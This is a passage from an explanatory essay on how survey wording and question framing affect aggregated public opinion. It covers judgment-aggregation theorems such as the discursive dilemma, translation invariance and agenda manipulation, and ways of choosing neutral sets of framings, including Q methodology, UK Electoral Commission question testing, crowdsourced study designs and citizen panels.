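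The uncertainty can be large, for the same reason that split-ballot results give only bounds on the share of consistent respondents. If 41 of a hundred people say yes under each of three frames, anywhere from 12 to 61 of them could be saying yes under most frames. Suppose the true pattern is this:

| Group | Number of people |
|---|---|
| Yes under all three frames | 15 |
| Yes under frames 1 and 2 only | 13 |
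| Yes under frames 1 and 3 only | 13 |
| Yes under frames 2 and 3 only | 13 |
| No under all three frames | 46 |

"Yes" loses by 59 to 41 under each of the three frames, but wins by 54 to 46 if each person's answers are combined into one before people are counted. The only way to find out whether the order matters is to ask the same people under all three frames.

Asking the same people a question under several framings can change their answers. Some people will remember what they said and repeat it to seem consistent. Others will carry a consideration from one framing into the next, as many Americans did with the idea of evenhandedness in Hyman and Sheatsley's study of attitudes toward communist reporters.

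The people-first result could reverse if some people simply repeat their first answer. Suppose the pollster randomises the order of the frames, and a share *c* of each group repeats its first answer throughout. Among the 39 switchers, two thirds of the repeaters will start with a frame that gets a yes from them, and the other third will start with no and repeat it. The people-first count for yes is therefore 54 − 13*c*, which falls below 50 if more than 31 percent of people repeat themselves. If everyone does, it falls to 41, the cross-frame average, which is also the result a split-ballot survey would give.

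A useful check for carry-over is to compare answers to a frame when it comes first with answers when it comes later. With 1,500 respondents and three frames in random order, about 500 people see each frame first, and a carry-over effect of more than about 5 points should usually be visible. But this check compares totals, and repetition in the example leaves every total at 41 percent, so the check would miss the repetition even if it had eliminated the majority for yes.

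The pollster could instead ask some people the question under each frame in separate interviews several weeks apart, and see whether they change their answers more often than people who see all the frames at once. The gap makes it harder for people to remember their earlier answers, but it also gives them time to change their minds for other reasons. Some would change their answers even if the wording stayed the same, as in Zaller and Feldman's interviews. A third group that answers under the same frame each time would show how often to expect such changes.

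### Which majority should count?

The best argument for combining each person's answers first is that public decisions are supposed to answer to people, and framings aren't entitled to votes. In the five-person table, persons 1, 2 and 3 could reasonably object that they form a majority for yes, and that yes lost only because each framing turned a different one of them against it.

However, taking the answer a person gives most often is a questionable way to decide what that person wants. If the pollster adds two copies of frame 3 to the original table, person 1 says no under three of the five frames. The people-first result changes from yes to no, although nobody has changed their mind. Respect for persons is therefore a better reason to ask people which answer they stand by than to tally their answers.

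The case for counting under each frame first is that everyone in a real vote answers the same wording, as Houston's voters did on affirmative action. Each column of the five-person table is a rough estimate of the result of a referendum with that wording, and yes would lose all three. A government that acted on the people-first majority could therefore lose a referendum on its decision, whichever wording it chose.

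One theory of democracy seems to support this approach. Arrhenius's *Defining Democratic Decision Making* discusses Torbjörn Tännsjö's proposal that a collective choice is democratic, roughly, if it follows the majority's preference and would have gone the other way had the majority preferred the other option. Tännsjö equates a voter's preference with the one they show by voting, so on his view the answer a person gives under most frames is not a preference until they have voted for it. But the theory doesn't determine which wording should be on the ballot, and it gives no reason to decide between frames by majority, which would let a frame with 51 percent for yes cancel out one with 90 percent for no.

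Split-ballot results may also be poor forecasts of a real vote, because a campaign exposes voters to several frames before they vote. Amsalem and Zoizner found smaller framing effects when people encountered competing frames. Someone who wants to know whether a policy would pass a referendum can look at the results for each likely wording without combining them.

If a pollster needs a single verdict and has only split-ballot data, it is safer to average support across the framings and apply the majority threshold once, at the end. The average takes account of the size of each majority and is the same whether people or framings are combined first. A pollster who can interview the same people under every framing can also ask for their considered answer. If that answer has majority support and the average does not, the considered answer is better evidence of what people want, as long as the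 majority does not depend on the order in which they saw the framings.

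## Can any voting rule be immune to how the question is put?

Public decisions often involve several connected questions, and the result can depend on which ones people vote on directly, even if nobody's answers change with the wording. Researchers in judgment aggregation, the study of how groups can combine their members' answers to such questions, have proved several theorems about which voting rules avoid this problem.

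Cariani, Pauly and Snyder (2008), in *Decision framing in judgment aggregation*, adapt an example from 1991, when the German parliament debated moving parliament and the government from Bonn to Berlin. They imagine a committee of three people who vote on each institution separately:

| | Should parliament move? | Should the government move? | Should both move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
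| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

A majority wants to move parliament, and a different majority wants to move the government, but only member 1 wants to move both. The majority's answers therefore contradict one another, even though each member's answers are consistent. This is called the discursive dilemma.

The German parliament also considered a motion to keep the two institutions together. If each must be in either Bonn or Berlin, the committee could have started from a different pair of questions:

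| | Should parliament move? | Should the two be in the same city? | Should both move? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Member 3 | No | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **No** | **No** |

No member has changed their mind. Member 3 still wants only the government to move, so they say no to both questions. But majorities now want parliament in Berlin and the two institutions in different cities, so the government stays in Bonn. The committee could equally well vote on whether the government should move and whether the two should be together, and majorities would then send the government to Berlin and leave parliament in Bonn. Each member's preferred plan wins under one of these pairs of questions.

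Voting directly on the possible plans doesn't help, because there are four of them and a majority opposes each one.

Averaging numerical answers can cause the same problem. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2026) gives an example in which three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers and its GDP, which is the product of the other two. Each expert's figures are consistent, but multiplying the average estimates of output per worker and number of workers gives a GDP of €3,090 billion, while the average GDP estimate is about €3,016 billion. Similarly, asking people how much aid each poor family should get and how many families should get it could lead to a different budget from asking them about the budget directly.

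### What immunity would require

Cariani and colleagues call a voting rule translation invariant if replacing the basic questions with an equivalent set never changes the decision. With *k* basic yes-or-no questions, there are 2^*k* possible sets of answers, and changing the questions relabels those sets. Member 3's plan, for example, is "no, yes" in the first table and "no, no" in the second. If τ is the relabelling, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ are the voters' sets of answers and *F* is the voting rule, translation invariance requires that

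*F*(τ(*v*₁), …, τ(*v*ₙ)) = τ(*F*(*v*₁, …, *v*ₙ))

In words, translating everyone's answers and then voting must give the same decision as voting and then translating the result.

Without this property, a group has to agree on its basic questions before it can vote, and anyone who can predict the votes will push for the questions that suit them. Cariani and colleagues also see no reason why every problem should have one natural set of basic questions. Their argument is convincing in the German case, where parliament considered motions of all three kinds, but less so where the answer to one question is plainly a reason for answering another a certain way. For example, a city might sensibly ask whether a rally would be dangerous before asking whether to ban it.

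Their main theorem applies when *n* voters face at least log₂(*n* + 2) basic questions, which means there are at least *n* + 2 possible sets of answers. A translation-invariant rule must then adopt one voter's complete set of answers, and must choose that voter based solely on which voters gave identical sets of answers. The threshold is only 7 questions for 100 voters, 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

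To see why the rule must adopt a voter's own answers, suppose it chose a set *w* that no voter holds. The voters hold at most *n* different sets, so there must be another set, *x*, that nobody holds either. We can choose new basic questions that swap the labels of *w* and *x* and leave the other labels alone. Every ballot looks the same as before, so the rule returns the same label. But that label now stands for *x*, so the decision has changed even though no voter has changed their views.

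The pattern of agreement matters for a similar reason. Suppose that in each of two votes, voters 1 and 2 agree completely and voter 3 differs from them. Some translation turns one vote's ballots into the other's, so the rule must follow the same voter both times.

The Bonn committee falls just below the threshold, because it has three voters and only four possible plans. A translation-invariant rule could therefore choose a plan that nobody holds, but that plan would leave both institutions in Bonn.

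Above the threshold, a translation-invariant rule cannot treat all voters alike. If every voter gives a different set of answers, the pattern of agreement gives no reason to prefer one voter to another, so the rule has to favour someone in advance, say voter 1. If voters 1 and 2 swapped ballots, the result would change, which violates the anonymity condition in May's theorem.

Cariani and colleagues also prove that such a rule must either always follow the same voter, a dictator, or sometimes let people gain by misreporting their views. One translation-invariant rule adopts the most common complete set of answers and breaks ties in favour of the voter with the lowest number. The Bonn members all disagree, so member 1 wins and both institutions move. But if member 2 pretends to agree with member 3, the two of them outvote member 1 and only the government moves. Member 2 gains from this if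 they mainly want Bonn to keep one of the institutions.

### What if the group can leave questions undecided?

Cariani and colleagues blame the unequal treatment of voters on the need to break ties. The standard theory requires a group to answer every question. If the group can leave some questions open, it can adopt the most common complete set of answers and, in a tie, accept only what the tied sets have in common. In the Bonn example, all three sets tie, so the committee concludes that at least one institution should move, without deciding which. This rule is translation invariant and treats all voters equally, though an official who has to act would still need a default.

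The rule's drawback is that it ignores partial agreement. Suppose a hundred people answer ten yes-or-no questions. Three of them say no to everything. The other 97 all say yes to the first three questions, but no two of them give the same answers to the remaining seven. The most common complete set of answers is "no" to everything, so it wins with three supporters, even though the other 97 people reject its first three answers.

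How much two people agree depends on which questions they are asked, so the obvious repair, giving people partial credit for agreeing on most of the questions, does not make a rule immune to framing. For example, members 2 and 3 of the committee disagree on both basic questions in the first table but on only one in the second. Cariani and colleagues prove that a measure of disagreement is translation invariant only if it treats all different sets of answers as equally far apart. Under such a measure, someone who shares nine of your ten answers is no closer to you than someone who shares none. A voting advice application that counts shared answers is therefore not translation invariant, but few users would want it to ignore partial agreement.

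A compromise is to apply the rule separately to small groups of related questions, as Cariani and colleagues suggest. In the example of the hundred people, the 97 would then win on the first three questions if these formed their own group. *Agenda Separability in Judgment Aggregation* (Lang, Slavkovik and Vesic, 2016) studies a related requirement, that unrelated groups of questions should get the same answers whether people vote on them together or separately. Some known voting rules satisfy it. But somebody has to decide which questions are related, and the result is immune only to rewording within each group.

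### Can whoever sets the agenda decide the result?

Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, considers a person who controls which questions go to a vote. In his example, the chair of a central bank's board wants it to predict inflation, although two of its three members don't expect any. The chair takes the question about inflation off the agenda and replaces it with two others:

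| | Will the economy grow? (new) | If it grows, will prices rise? (new) | Will prices rise? (removed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Member 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Member 3 | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

The board answers yes to both new questions, and those answers together imply that prices will rise. *An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes another trick, bundling, which combines several issues into one question. The original Houston question may be an example, because it asked voters to ban both discrimination, which few people defend, and "preferential treatment".

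Dietrich defines three kinds of protection against a change of agenda:

| Protection | What a change of agenda cannot do | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | Reverse the answer to a question that is on both agendas | A dictator on some agendas, such as ranking three or more options, if the rule follows the voters whenever they all agree completely |
| Full | Reverse any answer, including one that only follows from other answers | A dictator, or a rule that ignores the votes, whenever there is more than one question |
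| Focal | Reverse an answer that everyone accepts, including one that only follows from their other answers | No dictator by itself, but one on almost all agendas when combined with basic protection |

The chair's trick shows that the voting rule lacks full protection, because "no inflation" was an explicit answer on the first agenda, while the answers on the second only imply "inflation".

Basic protection requires propositionwise voting, where the result on each question depends only on the votes on that question. Otherwise the chair could change one answer by adding or removing other questions. Focal protection requires the group to respect implicit consensus, which means accepting anything that each member's answers imply. Suppose three people vote on whether to fund hospitals, schools and police, and each approves a different two of the three. Separate majority votes approve all three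 projects, but everyone would have voted no if the agenda had included a question on whether to fund all three.

Respecting implicit consensus means that the group must always adopt some member's complete set of answers. The members all accept that the right set is one of those they hold, so the group must accept this too. Cariani and colleagues derived the same condition from translation invariance.

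Dietrich proves that propositionwise voting and respect for implicit consensus together produce a dictator on almost every agenda with at least three questions. The argument is fairly short for three unrelated questions. A group of voters is decisive if a question passes when they say yes and everyone else says no.

1. If each voter gives the same answer to two questions, the result must be the same on both, because it has to match somebody's answers. A group that is decisive on one question is therefore decisive on all of them.
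2. Take a decisive group that contains no smaller decisive group, and suppose it has at least two members. Split it into two parts. Let the whole group say yes to question 1, one part say yes to question 2, and the other part say yes to question 3. Question 1 passes and the others fail, but nobody answered "yes, no, no". The group must therefore have only one member.
3. Two people cannot each be decisive alone. If one said yes only to question 1 and the other said yes only to question 2, both questions would pass, although nobody said yes to both.
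4. Extra supporters cannot defeat a question that the decisive person backs. Otherwise question 1 could pass with that person's vote alone while question 2 failed with more support, and nobody would have answered "yes, no". So this person always gets their way.

The main exception is an agenda whose questions form a scale, such as whether prices will rise by at most 1 percent, at most 2 percent or at most 3 percent. Majority voting works on such an agenda because it always gives the same answers as the person in the middle. A survey about how much to spend on aid to the poor could use questions of this kind, and the result would be the median amount. Dietrich and List point out that this is the only amount that one majority thinks is not too high and another thinks is not too low. But this works only while spending is the only issue, because once people must also decide who should receive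 the aid, the questions no longer form a single scale.

Where there is no such scale, respect for implicit consensus is probably the requirement to give up, because it is very demanding. For example, if everyone ranks the same option second, the group must rank it second too, although many people would consider it an excellent compromise that the group should rank first. But without this requirement, a change of agenda can sometimes overturn a conclusion that everyone accepts.

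### When the wording changes the answers

These theorems assume that people's views stay the same however the problem is formulated. Dietrich states this assumption explicitly and notes that if views did change, there would be further ways to manipulate the agenda. Survey framing is one way to do this.

The two problems differ even for a single yes-or-no question. The only way to translate such a question is to reverse it, as when "Should the city allow the rally?" becomes "Should the city forbid the rally?" If 51 of 101 people would allow the rally and the other 50 would forbid it, majority rule lets the rally go ahead under either question, so it is translation invariant in this case. The gap between "forbid" and "not allow" in surveys arises because the wording changes people's answers, which the theorems don't cover.

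Gold and List's *Framing as Path Dependence* (2004) helps connect the two problems by applying to a single person a model that List had developed for group decisions. The person considers statements one at a time. If the statements they have already accepted settle the next one, they accept what those statements imply. Otherwise they go with their initial inclination. In this model, a person shows a framing effect when their inclinations imply conflicting answers to the final question and the two frames lead them to consider the statements in orders that produce different answers.

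In the disease problem, for instance, someone may believe both that the risk of saving nobody is not worth taking and that it is unacceptable to condemn people to certain death. Describing the options in terms of lives saved brings the first belief to mind, so the person chooses the certain option, while describing them in terms of deaths brings up the second, so they choose the gamble. They stop thinking once they have an answer and may never notice that the two beliefs conflict.

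The Bonn committee behaves like such a person. One majority wants parliament in Berlin, another wants the government in Berlin, and a third wants the two in different cities. If the committee takes up these questions one at a time and lets earlier decisions settle later ones, it will overrule the majority on whichever question comes last.

But solving one problem would not solve the other. Even if every switcher settled on a single view, the committee's decision would still depend on which questions it chose. And even under a translation-invariant rule, people who answer differently to "forbid" and "not allow" would still cast different ballots depending on the wording.

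Gold and List prove that conflicting inclinations can produce a framing effect in their model, but whether real frames change the order of people's thoughts is an empirical question. They cite a study by Schkade and Johnson in which people chose one gamble over another but put a higher price on the one they had rejected. These people spent more of their time looking at the payoffs when setting prices than when choosing. That fits the model, though it doesn't show that the order of their thoughts caused the reversal. The model also assumes that people stick to what they have already accepted, though Gold and List acknowledge that someone might revise it instead.

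A more recent theorem covers a case in which the presentation does change the ballots. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou (2026), in *Anchor-proofness in Voting*, study approval voting, in which people can vote for as many options as they like. They assume that voters see the options one at a time and approve each one only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have seen so far. Suppose five residents find two projects, *a* and *b*, acceptable, but two prefer *a* and three prefer *b*. If everyone sees their favourite first, they approve only that one, and *b* wins three votes to two. If everyone sees *a* first, the three who prefer *b* approve both, and *a* wins five votes to three.

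Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that every rule based on approval ballots is vulnerable to the order in which options appear, unless it ignores the votes. Someone who finds every option acceptable will approve all of them if they appear from worst to best, but only the favourite if it appears first. An immune rule would therefore have to treat a vote for everything the same as a vote for *a* alone, and also the same as a vote for *b* alone, so it would have to treat supporters of *a* and supporters of *b* alike.

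Their voters are unusually suggestible, since after seeing one good option they reject every worse one that follows. The theorem therefore shows what could happen in the worst case, but is little evidence of how often real votes would change. As with the order of frames, randomising would average over the effect without removing it.

### Do people at least agree on which voting rule to use?

If no rule is immune, a group might let its members choose one. Bonnefon (2009), in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, found that this choice also depends on how the problem is put. In the first of two experiments, 260 people in France read about seven experts assessing an employee. Four experts thought the employee was competent and four thought the employee was motivated, but only two thought both. Participants had to decide whether the employee was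 "competent and motivated" after seeing an argument for each of two methods. Voting on each quality separately gives a majority for yes, while a single vote on the combined question gives a majority for no.

Later in the session, the same people answered a version with the same numbers but with "incompetent" and "unmotivated" in place of the original words. A second experiment, with 244 other people, used "or" instead of "and" and changed the experts' opinions so that separate votes gave "no" and the combined vote gave "yes".

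| Is the employee… | Separate votes | Combined vote | Participants who sided with separate votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| competent and motivated? | Yes | No | 61% |
| incompetent and unmotivated? | Yes | No | 45% |
| competent or motivated? | No | Yes | 43% |
| incompetent or unmotivated? | No | Yes | 56% |

In both experiments, the majority changed sides when the words became negative, although the same people answered both versions and the arguments had the same structure. Bonnefon suggests that positive words make people worry about wrongly denying someone a good assessment, while negative words make them worry about wrongly giving someone a bad one. They then favour the procedure less likely to lead to the mistake they fear. Everyone saw the positive version first, so the order might have affected the results.

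The positive and negative versions also describe different facts, since four experts call the employee competent in one and incompetent in the other. In all four rows of the table, between 55 and 61 percent of participants reached the conclusion kinder to the employee. Someone who believes in giving employees the benefit of the doubt could therefore change procedures without being inconsistent.

But such a person is choosing the procedure for its result, much as consistent supporters of X would if they could vote on the frame. Bonnefon's participants could see which result each procedure would give before they chose. A pollster who wants the public to choose a voting rule on its merits should ask before anyone knows which answer each rule would give.

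## Who should write the framings?

Every method of combining answers starts from a set of framings that somebody has chosen, so a pollster who can no longer pick the wording that gives the result they want can pick the set instead. Suppose the rally question has ten possible wordings, and support for a permit under them is 40, 43, 45, 47, 49, 52, 54, 56, 58 and 61 percent. A pollster who uses one wording can report a result as low as 40 percent or as high as 61. If they have to average four wordings, they can still get a result as low as about 44 percent or as high as about 57, depending on which four they choose. The average of all ten is 50.5 percent.

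The other methods are no safer. Someone who wants the permit to have a majority under every framing can use only the five wordings that produce one, and someone who wants to prevent that result needs to include just one of the other five. When respondents are asked which framings they endorse, they can choose only from the ones they see.

Drawing the four wordings at random from the ten would remove most of this power, because the average would then usually be within about three points of 50.5, but somebody would still have to write the ten.

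### The decisions behind a frame set

Choosing a frame set involves several decisions, which call for different kinds of knowledge:

| Decision | In the rally example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Which wordings ask the same question? | Would the city do the same thing after a yes to "allow the rally" as after a no to "forbid the rally"? | Mostly law and fact |
| Which considerations are relevant? | Should any wording mention violence, policing costs or free speech? | Moral and political judgment |
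| How many frames should there be? | Four or twelve? | Statistics and the budget |
| When should collection stop? | Is a wording that arrives the day before the poll too late? | A deadline or rule announced in advance |

A lawyer could confirm that the two Houston wordings had the same legal effect, but could not determine whether voters should have been thinking about equal treatment or about the city's programmes. Bartels asks who should decide which principles are "really at stake" in such a vote. Borrowing an official text does not avoid the problem. Houston's original wording came almost directly from the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the council still replaced it.

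Pollsters know more than most people about how many framings a survey needs, but they have no special authority on which considerations matter. There is no good reason for the same people to make all four decisions.

### Collecting what people already say

A pollster could take framings from public discussion instead of inventing them. Q methodology, which William Stephenson developed for psychology in the 1930s, does something similar with opinions. Researchers collect statements about a topic, choose a few dozen and ask participants to rank them. Participants often supply the statements themselves. This avoids some of the bias that researchers would introduce by writing the statements, but Lovett, Takshe and Kamkar point out in *Evaluation of Environmental Policy with Q Methodology* that researchers can bring bias back when they choose which statements to use.

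Brown, Baltrinic and Jencius (2019), in *From Concourse to Q Sample to Testing Theory*, show how the choice works. Forty-eight graduates of a US State Department-funded programme for secondary school teachers from around the world wrote more than 45,000 words about what happened when they went home. The researchers turned these into 562 statements of opinion but wanted only 50. One broad theme, setting an example, accounted for 189 statements, so a random draw would have given it about 17 of the 50 places. The researchers instead sorted the statements into ten categories, two for each of five themes, and took five from each category, which gave setting an example ten places. Within each category, they chose statements that differed as much as possible.

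Stephenson had good reason to prefer balanced categories to a random draw. The psychiatrist Carl Jung wrote more statements describing introverts than extraverts, so a random sample of them would be lopsided too. Political discussion can be lopsided because some groups are better organised. If one campaign sends 400 of the 500 letters a city receives about the rally, about four in five randomly drawn framings will come from that campaign.

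Balanced categories limit this advantage, but they give power to whoever defines them. If the categories are "rights" and "safety", half of the framings will be about rights, but the share rises to three quarters if the pollster splits "rights" into free speech, peaceful assembly and equal treatment. Brown and colleagues took their categories from a well-known textbook on leadership, which was reasonable for a programme that trained leaders, but most political disputes have no agreed textbook. The psychologist Jack Block objected in 1961 that other psychologists would rarely sort Stephenson's statements into the same categories as Stephenson had.

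Researchers also edit the statements they collect. One teacher wrote about being lucky to have "a very broad-minded Principal", but the version participants could rank referred to supportive "administrators" instead. This kind of edit hardly matters in a study of teachers, but it might in a study of framing, because some equally small changes of wording have moved answers by 20 points or more.

### Asking opponents to approve the materials

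The Program for Public Consultation, an American research group, gives people a briefing and arguments before asking what they think. According to its *What is Public Consultation?*, it invites policymakers and advocates on different sides to propose this material and give it final approval. In surveys of this kind, according to Voice of the People's *What is a Policymaking Simulation?*, respondents read a short briefing on a policy, evaluate arguments for and against it, and then recommend what their elected officials should do.

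Opponents are good at catching each other's loaded phrases, so this procedure makes it hard to slip in a one-sided briefing. It works less well for people who belong to neither side. The marchers and the police might both approve a set of framings about free speech and violence, while local shopkeepers would rather discuss moving the rally to another street. The two sides may share an interest in leaving that option out.

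If both sides must approve every framing, each can block the considerations that hurt its case most, and the remaining framings may influence nobody. It would be better to let each side write an equal number of framings and let its opponents object only to factual errors. Respondents would then see each side's best case. The side with the better writers would still have an advantage, because strong framings tend to influence people more than weak ones.

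### Testing the question on voters

The UK's Electoral Commission, an independent body that regulates elections, has to advise Parliament on whether voters can understand a proposed referendum question. It interviews members of the public, consults experts on plain language and asks would-be campaigners for their views. It recommended changes before both of these votes:

| Vote | Proposed question | Recommended question |
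|---|---|---|
| Scottish independence, 2014 | Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country? (Yes/No) | Should Scotland be an independent country? (Yes/No) |
| Membership of the European Union, 2016 | Should the United Kingdom remain a member of the European Union? (Yes/No) | The same, with "or leave the European Union" added at the end (Remain/Leave) |

For the Scottish question, the research company Ipsos interviewed 203 people in depth and held ten focus groups with another 62. Ipsos' *Referendum on Scottish Independence* reports that people found the question clear and could answer it as they intended. But both supporters and opponents of independence thought that "Do you agree" leaned towards yes. They did not expect it to affect the result much, though they thought it might sway people who were very undecided or "easily led". The Commission recommended dropping the phrase,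 and, according to Lib Dem Voice's *Electoral Commission advises SNP to change Independence Referendum question*, both sides quickly accepted.

The European question took longer. The Commission first tested wordings in 2013, for an earlier bill. LSE's *The Electoral Commission’s advice to Parliament about the wording of any referendum* quotes the Commission's finding that every yes-or-no version that made clear the UK was already a member seemed biased to some people. The version with the answers "remain" and "leave" seemed the most neutral. However, Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 29th October 2013* (2013) records that the Commission had not tried variations on it or heard from campaigners. The Commission therefore offered Parliament both formats, and the 2015 bill used yes and no.

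The Electoral Commission (2015) then tested the bill's question with five focus groups and 89 interviews. People understood it, but some complained that it mentioned only the option to remain and that "yes" stood for the status quo. The Commission judged that the question was "not significantly leading". It still recommended changing the question, because campaigners for leaving, and some of the public, might not accept a vote to remain if they thought the question was unfair.

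So the Commission was mainly correcting a perception of bias. An experiment from June 2015 suggests that the bias itself was small. YouGov's *EU referendum wording* (2015) asked one group of more than 2,300 people whether the UK should remain, and another group of the same size whether it should leave. Both groups could answer yes or no. Staying in led by 7 points when "yes" meant remain and by 8 when "yes" meant leave. With samples of that size, the experiment could have missed a change of about 5 points in the lead, which is enough to decide a close vote. Leave won the referendum by less than 4 points. YouGov also ran the experiment before the campaign, when neither side had yet had a chance to make "yes" its slogan.

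Interviews can show whether a question seems biased, but it takes an experiment to show whether its wording changes answers. A question can have either problem without the other. Wording that seems fair can still change many answers, since few people reading "not allow" would suspect that "forbid" gets a different result. The Commission can detect a loss of trust from its interviews, but it conducts far too few to measure a shift in votes.

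The Commission was also looking for one good question, because a ballot paper has room for only one. A neutral question can still leave out what matters most to some voters. McEwen notes in *A Question of Fairness?* that asking only whether Scotland should be an independent country leaves open what independence would involve. For a frame set, this kind of testing is more useful for filtering out wordings that people misunderstand or regard as a trick. It cannot show which acceptable wordings belong in the set.

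### Getting several teams to write separately

The best evidence on how much the writer matters comes from psychology. In *Crowdsourcing Hypothesis Tests*, Landy, Jia and colleagues (2020) recruited 15 teams to design short online studies of five research questions, mostly about moral judgment. One question was whether people judge someone's morals differently if that person keeps working without needing the money. Up to 13 teams worked on each question without seeing one another's designs, and the coordinators removed any hint of the expected answer. Including the original studies' materials, there were 64 designs. The coordinators then randomly assigned participants to designs, in two successive samples of about 7,500 people each.

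Studies by different designers produced statistically significant results in opposite directions for four of the five questions in the first sample and three in the second. Chance does not explain these differences, because the 64 results had a correlation of 0.92 between the two samples.

The question most like an opinion poll was whether people admit to automatic prejudices against negatively stereotyped groups. In the original study, about three quarters of students agreed, for example, that they "sometimes have prejudiced feelings" they feel unable to prevent. Participants in the new samples also tended to agree with the original statements. But across all the designs, the average answer was almost exactly neutral. Landy and colleagues suspect that softening words like "sometimes" made the original statements easy to accept.

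On this question, the standard deviation between designs was about 0.53 times the standard deviation of people's answers. If answers follow a bell curve and the average design splits people evenly, about 70 percent of people would agree under a design that far above the average and about 30 percent under one that far below, and a pollster who relied on a single team could report either figure.

A pollster could not solve this by hiring the best team. Differences between teams explained none of the variation in results, so a team whose design gave a high figure on one question was no more likely than the others to do so on the next. The overall results hardly changed when Landy and colleagues left out the 18 designs that independent scientists had rated lowest, so poor designs did not cause the variation either. Repeating a study with its original materials does not reveal the problem. All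 five original findings held up that way, but only two had convincing support across all the designs.

Independent teams therefore protect against the quirks of any one writer, but not against assumptions that all the writers share. The coordinators recruited teams through their own professional networks and acknowledge that this may have made the designs more alike. Five teams of political scientists from similar universities might all think of free speech and public safety but overlook the shopkeepers.

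### Combining features at random

A pollster can also break a question into features and let a computer combine them. This is a factorial design. For the rally, the features might be:

- the verb ("allow" or "forbid");
- the consideration mentioned (free speech, safety, both or neither);
- which answer comes first;
- whether the question mentions that the city has permitted similar rallies before.

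These combine to give 32 versions (2 × 4 × 2 × 2), and each respondent gets one at random. With 3,200 respondents, only about 100 see each version, but about 1,600 see each verb, so the pollster can estimate the average effect of changing the verb to within about 3.5 points. This procedure shows more clearly than any other here which part of the wording causes a difference.

The design stops anyone from picking a convenient combination of features, but somebody still chooses the features. If the pollster adds a fifth option to the list of considerations, such as the cost of policing, two of the five options are reasons to refuse a permit and only one is a reason to grant it. The average over all versions would shift toward refusal, even though the computer draws them fairly. Some combinations may also read oddly, and the pollster has to decide whether to remove them.

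Landy and colleagues compare their use of separate teams with an experiment by Baribault and colleagues, who randomised features such as colours, symbols and presentation speeds within one basic design. They suggest that separate teams may provide a wider-ranging test, since varying the features of one design cannot produce a fundamentally different one. The two approaches can be used together if several teams each propose features and a computer generates combinations of them.

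### Letting a random panel of citizens decide

Deciding which considerations are relevant requires political judgment, so a pollster could leave the decision to citizens chosen by lot. A panel of 25 might read every proposed framing, hear from the people who wrote them and vote on which to admit. This takes the decision away from pollsters, officials and campaigners, and gives people from unorganised groups at least a chance of a place on the panel.

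But panel members will also have views about the rally, and can vote for the framings that help their side. If 55 percent of the public favours a permit and every panel member votes this way, supporters of the permit will have a majority on 69 percent of randomly drawn panels and could reject every framing that hurts their side. If rejecting a framing takes two thirds of the panel, or 17 votes, they could do this on only 13 percent of panels. Letting a panel exclude only the framings that a large majority considers irrelevant or misleading is much safer than letting it choose its favourites.

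Bartels doubts that a meeting of randomly chosen citizens would have found a hidden consensus about how to word Houston's referendum. He adds that New England town meetings often involve false unanimity, with informal networks settling most important decisions in advance. A panel with a secret ballot would avoid some of these problems. Its job would also be easier than the one he describes, because it would only have to rule out unacceptable wordings, not agree on the best one. But whoever briefs and moderates the panel would still have some influence over it.

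### Rules for admitting and removing frames

Whichever procedure produces the framings, people need to know beforehand which ones will count. The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, sets an admissibility rule for referendum questions in its *Revised Code of Good Practice on Referendums*. A question must be clear, unbiased and not misleading, and it must not suggest an answer, particularly by mentioning the presumed consequences of the vote.

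This rule is too strict for a frame set. It would exclude "Given the risk of violence in the streets, should the marchers get a permit?" and most other emphasis frames, leaving framings that are nearly identical. Experts also don't agree on what neutrality requires. The Venice Commission also says that voters must be able to answer yes, no or with a blank vote. Taken literally, that would rule out the remain-or-leave question that the UK adopted because yes and no seemed biased.

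A better rule might admit any wording that is short, contains no false statement and would commit the city to the same action as the others. It would allow one-sided wordings, because the other side could propose its own. Both Houston wordings would pass. "Taking more of your taxes for welfare" might not, because a government could pay for welfare by cutting something else. The wording about violence would pass only if there really was a risk, so someone independent would have to rule on disputed facts.

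The pollster should publish the rule before seeing any results. That prevents the crudest manipulation, but the pollster may still be able to predict the results. Landy and colleagues asked 141 scientists to predict the result of each design from the materials alone. Their average predictions correlated with the results at 0.71. Much of that came from knowing which hypotheses would be supported, but the scientists could also partly predict which designs would give higher figures for the same hypothesis. An experienced pollster could probably do the same with framings, and could then write a rule that excludes those likely to give unwelcome results.

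It therefore matters who can propose framings. In Scotland, a panel set up by the parties that opposed independence drafted its own question, which would have asked voters whether they agreed or disagreed that Scotland should become an independent state. The Commission recommended neither side's wording, but a poll with several framings could have used both. Letting every citizen propose a framing would favour groups that can mobilise thousands of members, though sharing weight among similar framings would reduce the benefit of submitting copies. Giving each side the same number of framings avoids that problem but again treats the issue as having only two sides. A reasonable compromise is to reserve some framings for the recognised campaigns and choose the rest by lot from everyone else's proposals.

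### Do respondents think it is the same question?

A legal opinion that two wordings have the same effect is not much use if respondents understand the wordings differently. The pollster can check by showing pairs of wordings to a separate sample and asking, "If the city followed the public's answer, would it do the same thing in both cases?" The pollster might keep a pair if at least 80 percent say yes.

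"Solving the problems of the big cities" and "assistance to big cities" would probably fail this test, and they should. "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor" are a harder case. Bartels considers them the same question, but if a quarter of respondents thought they referred to different programmes, the test would exclude the pair behind the best-known framing effect in American polling. The pollster should then report the two results separately, because it is useful to know that people disagree about what "welfare" means.

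The people who write the framings should not have answered the question yet. Someone who has just given different answers to two wordings has a motive to say that the wordings are different questions, as many of the Cornell students did about their investments.

### When is the set complete?

Researchers who use Q methodology often stop collecting statements at "saturation", which STEPS Centre's *Methods Vignettes* describes as the point where new statements add no diversity to those already gathered. A pollster could similarly stop collecting framings once several proposals in a row add no new consideration.

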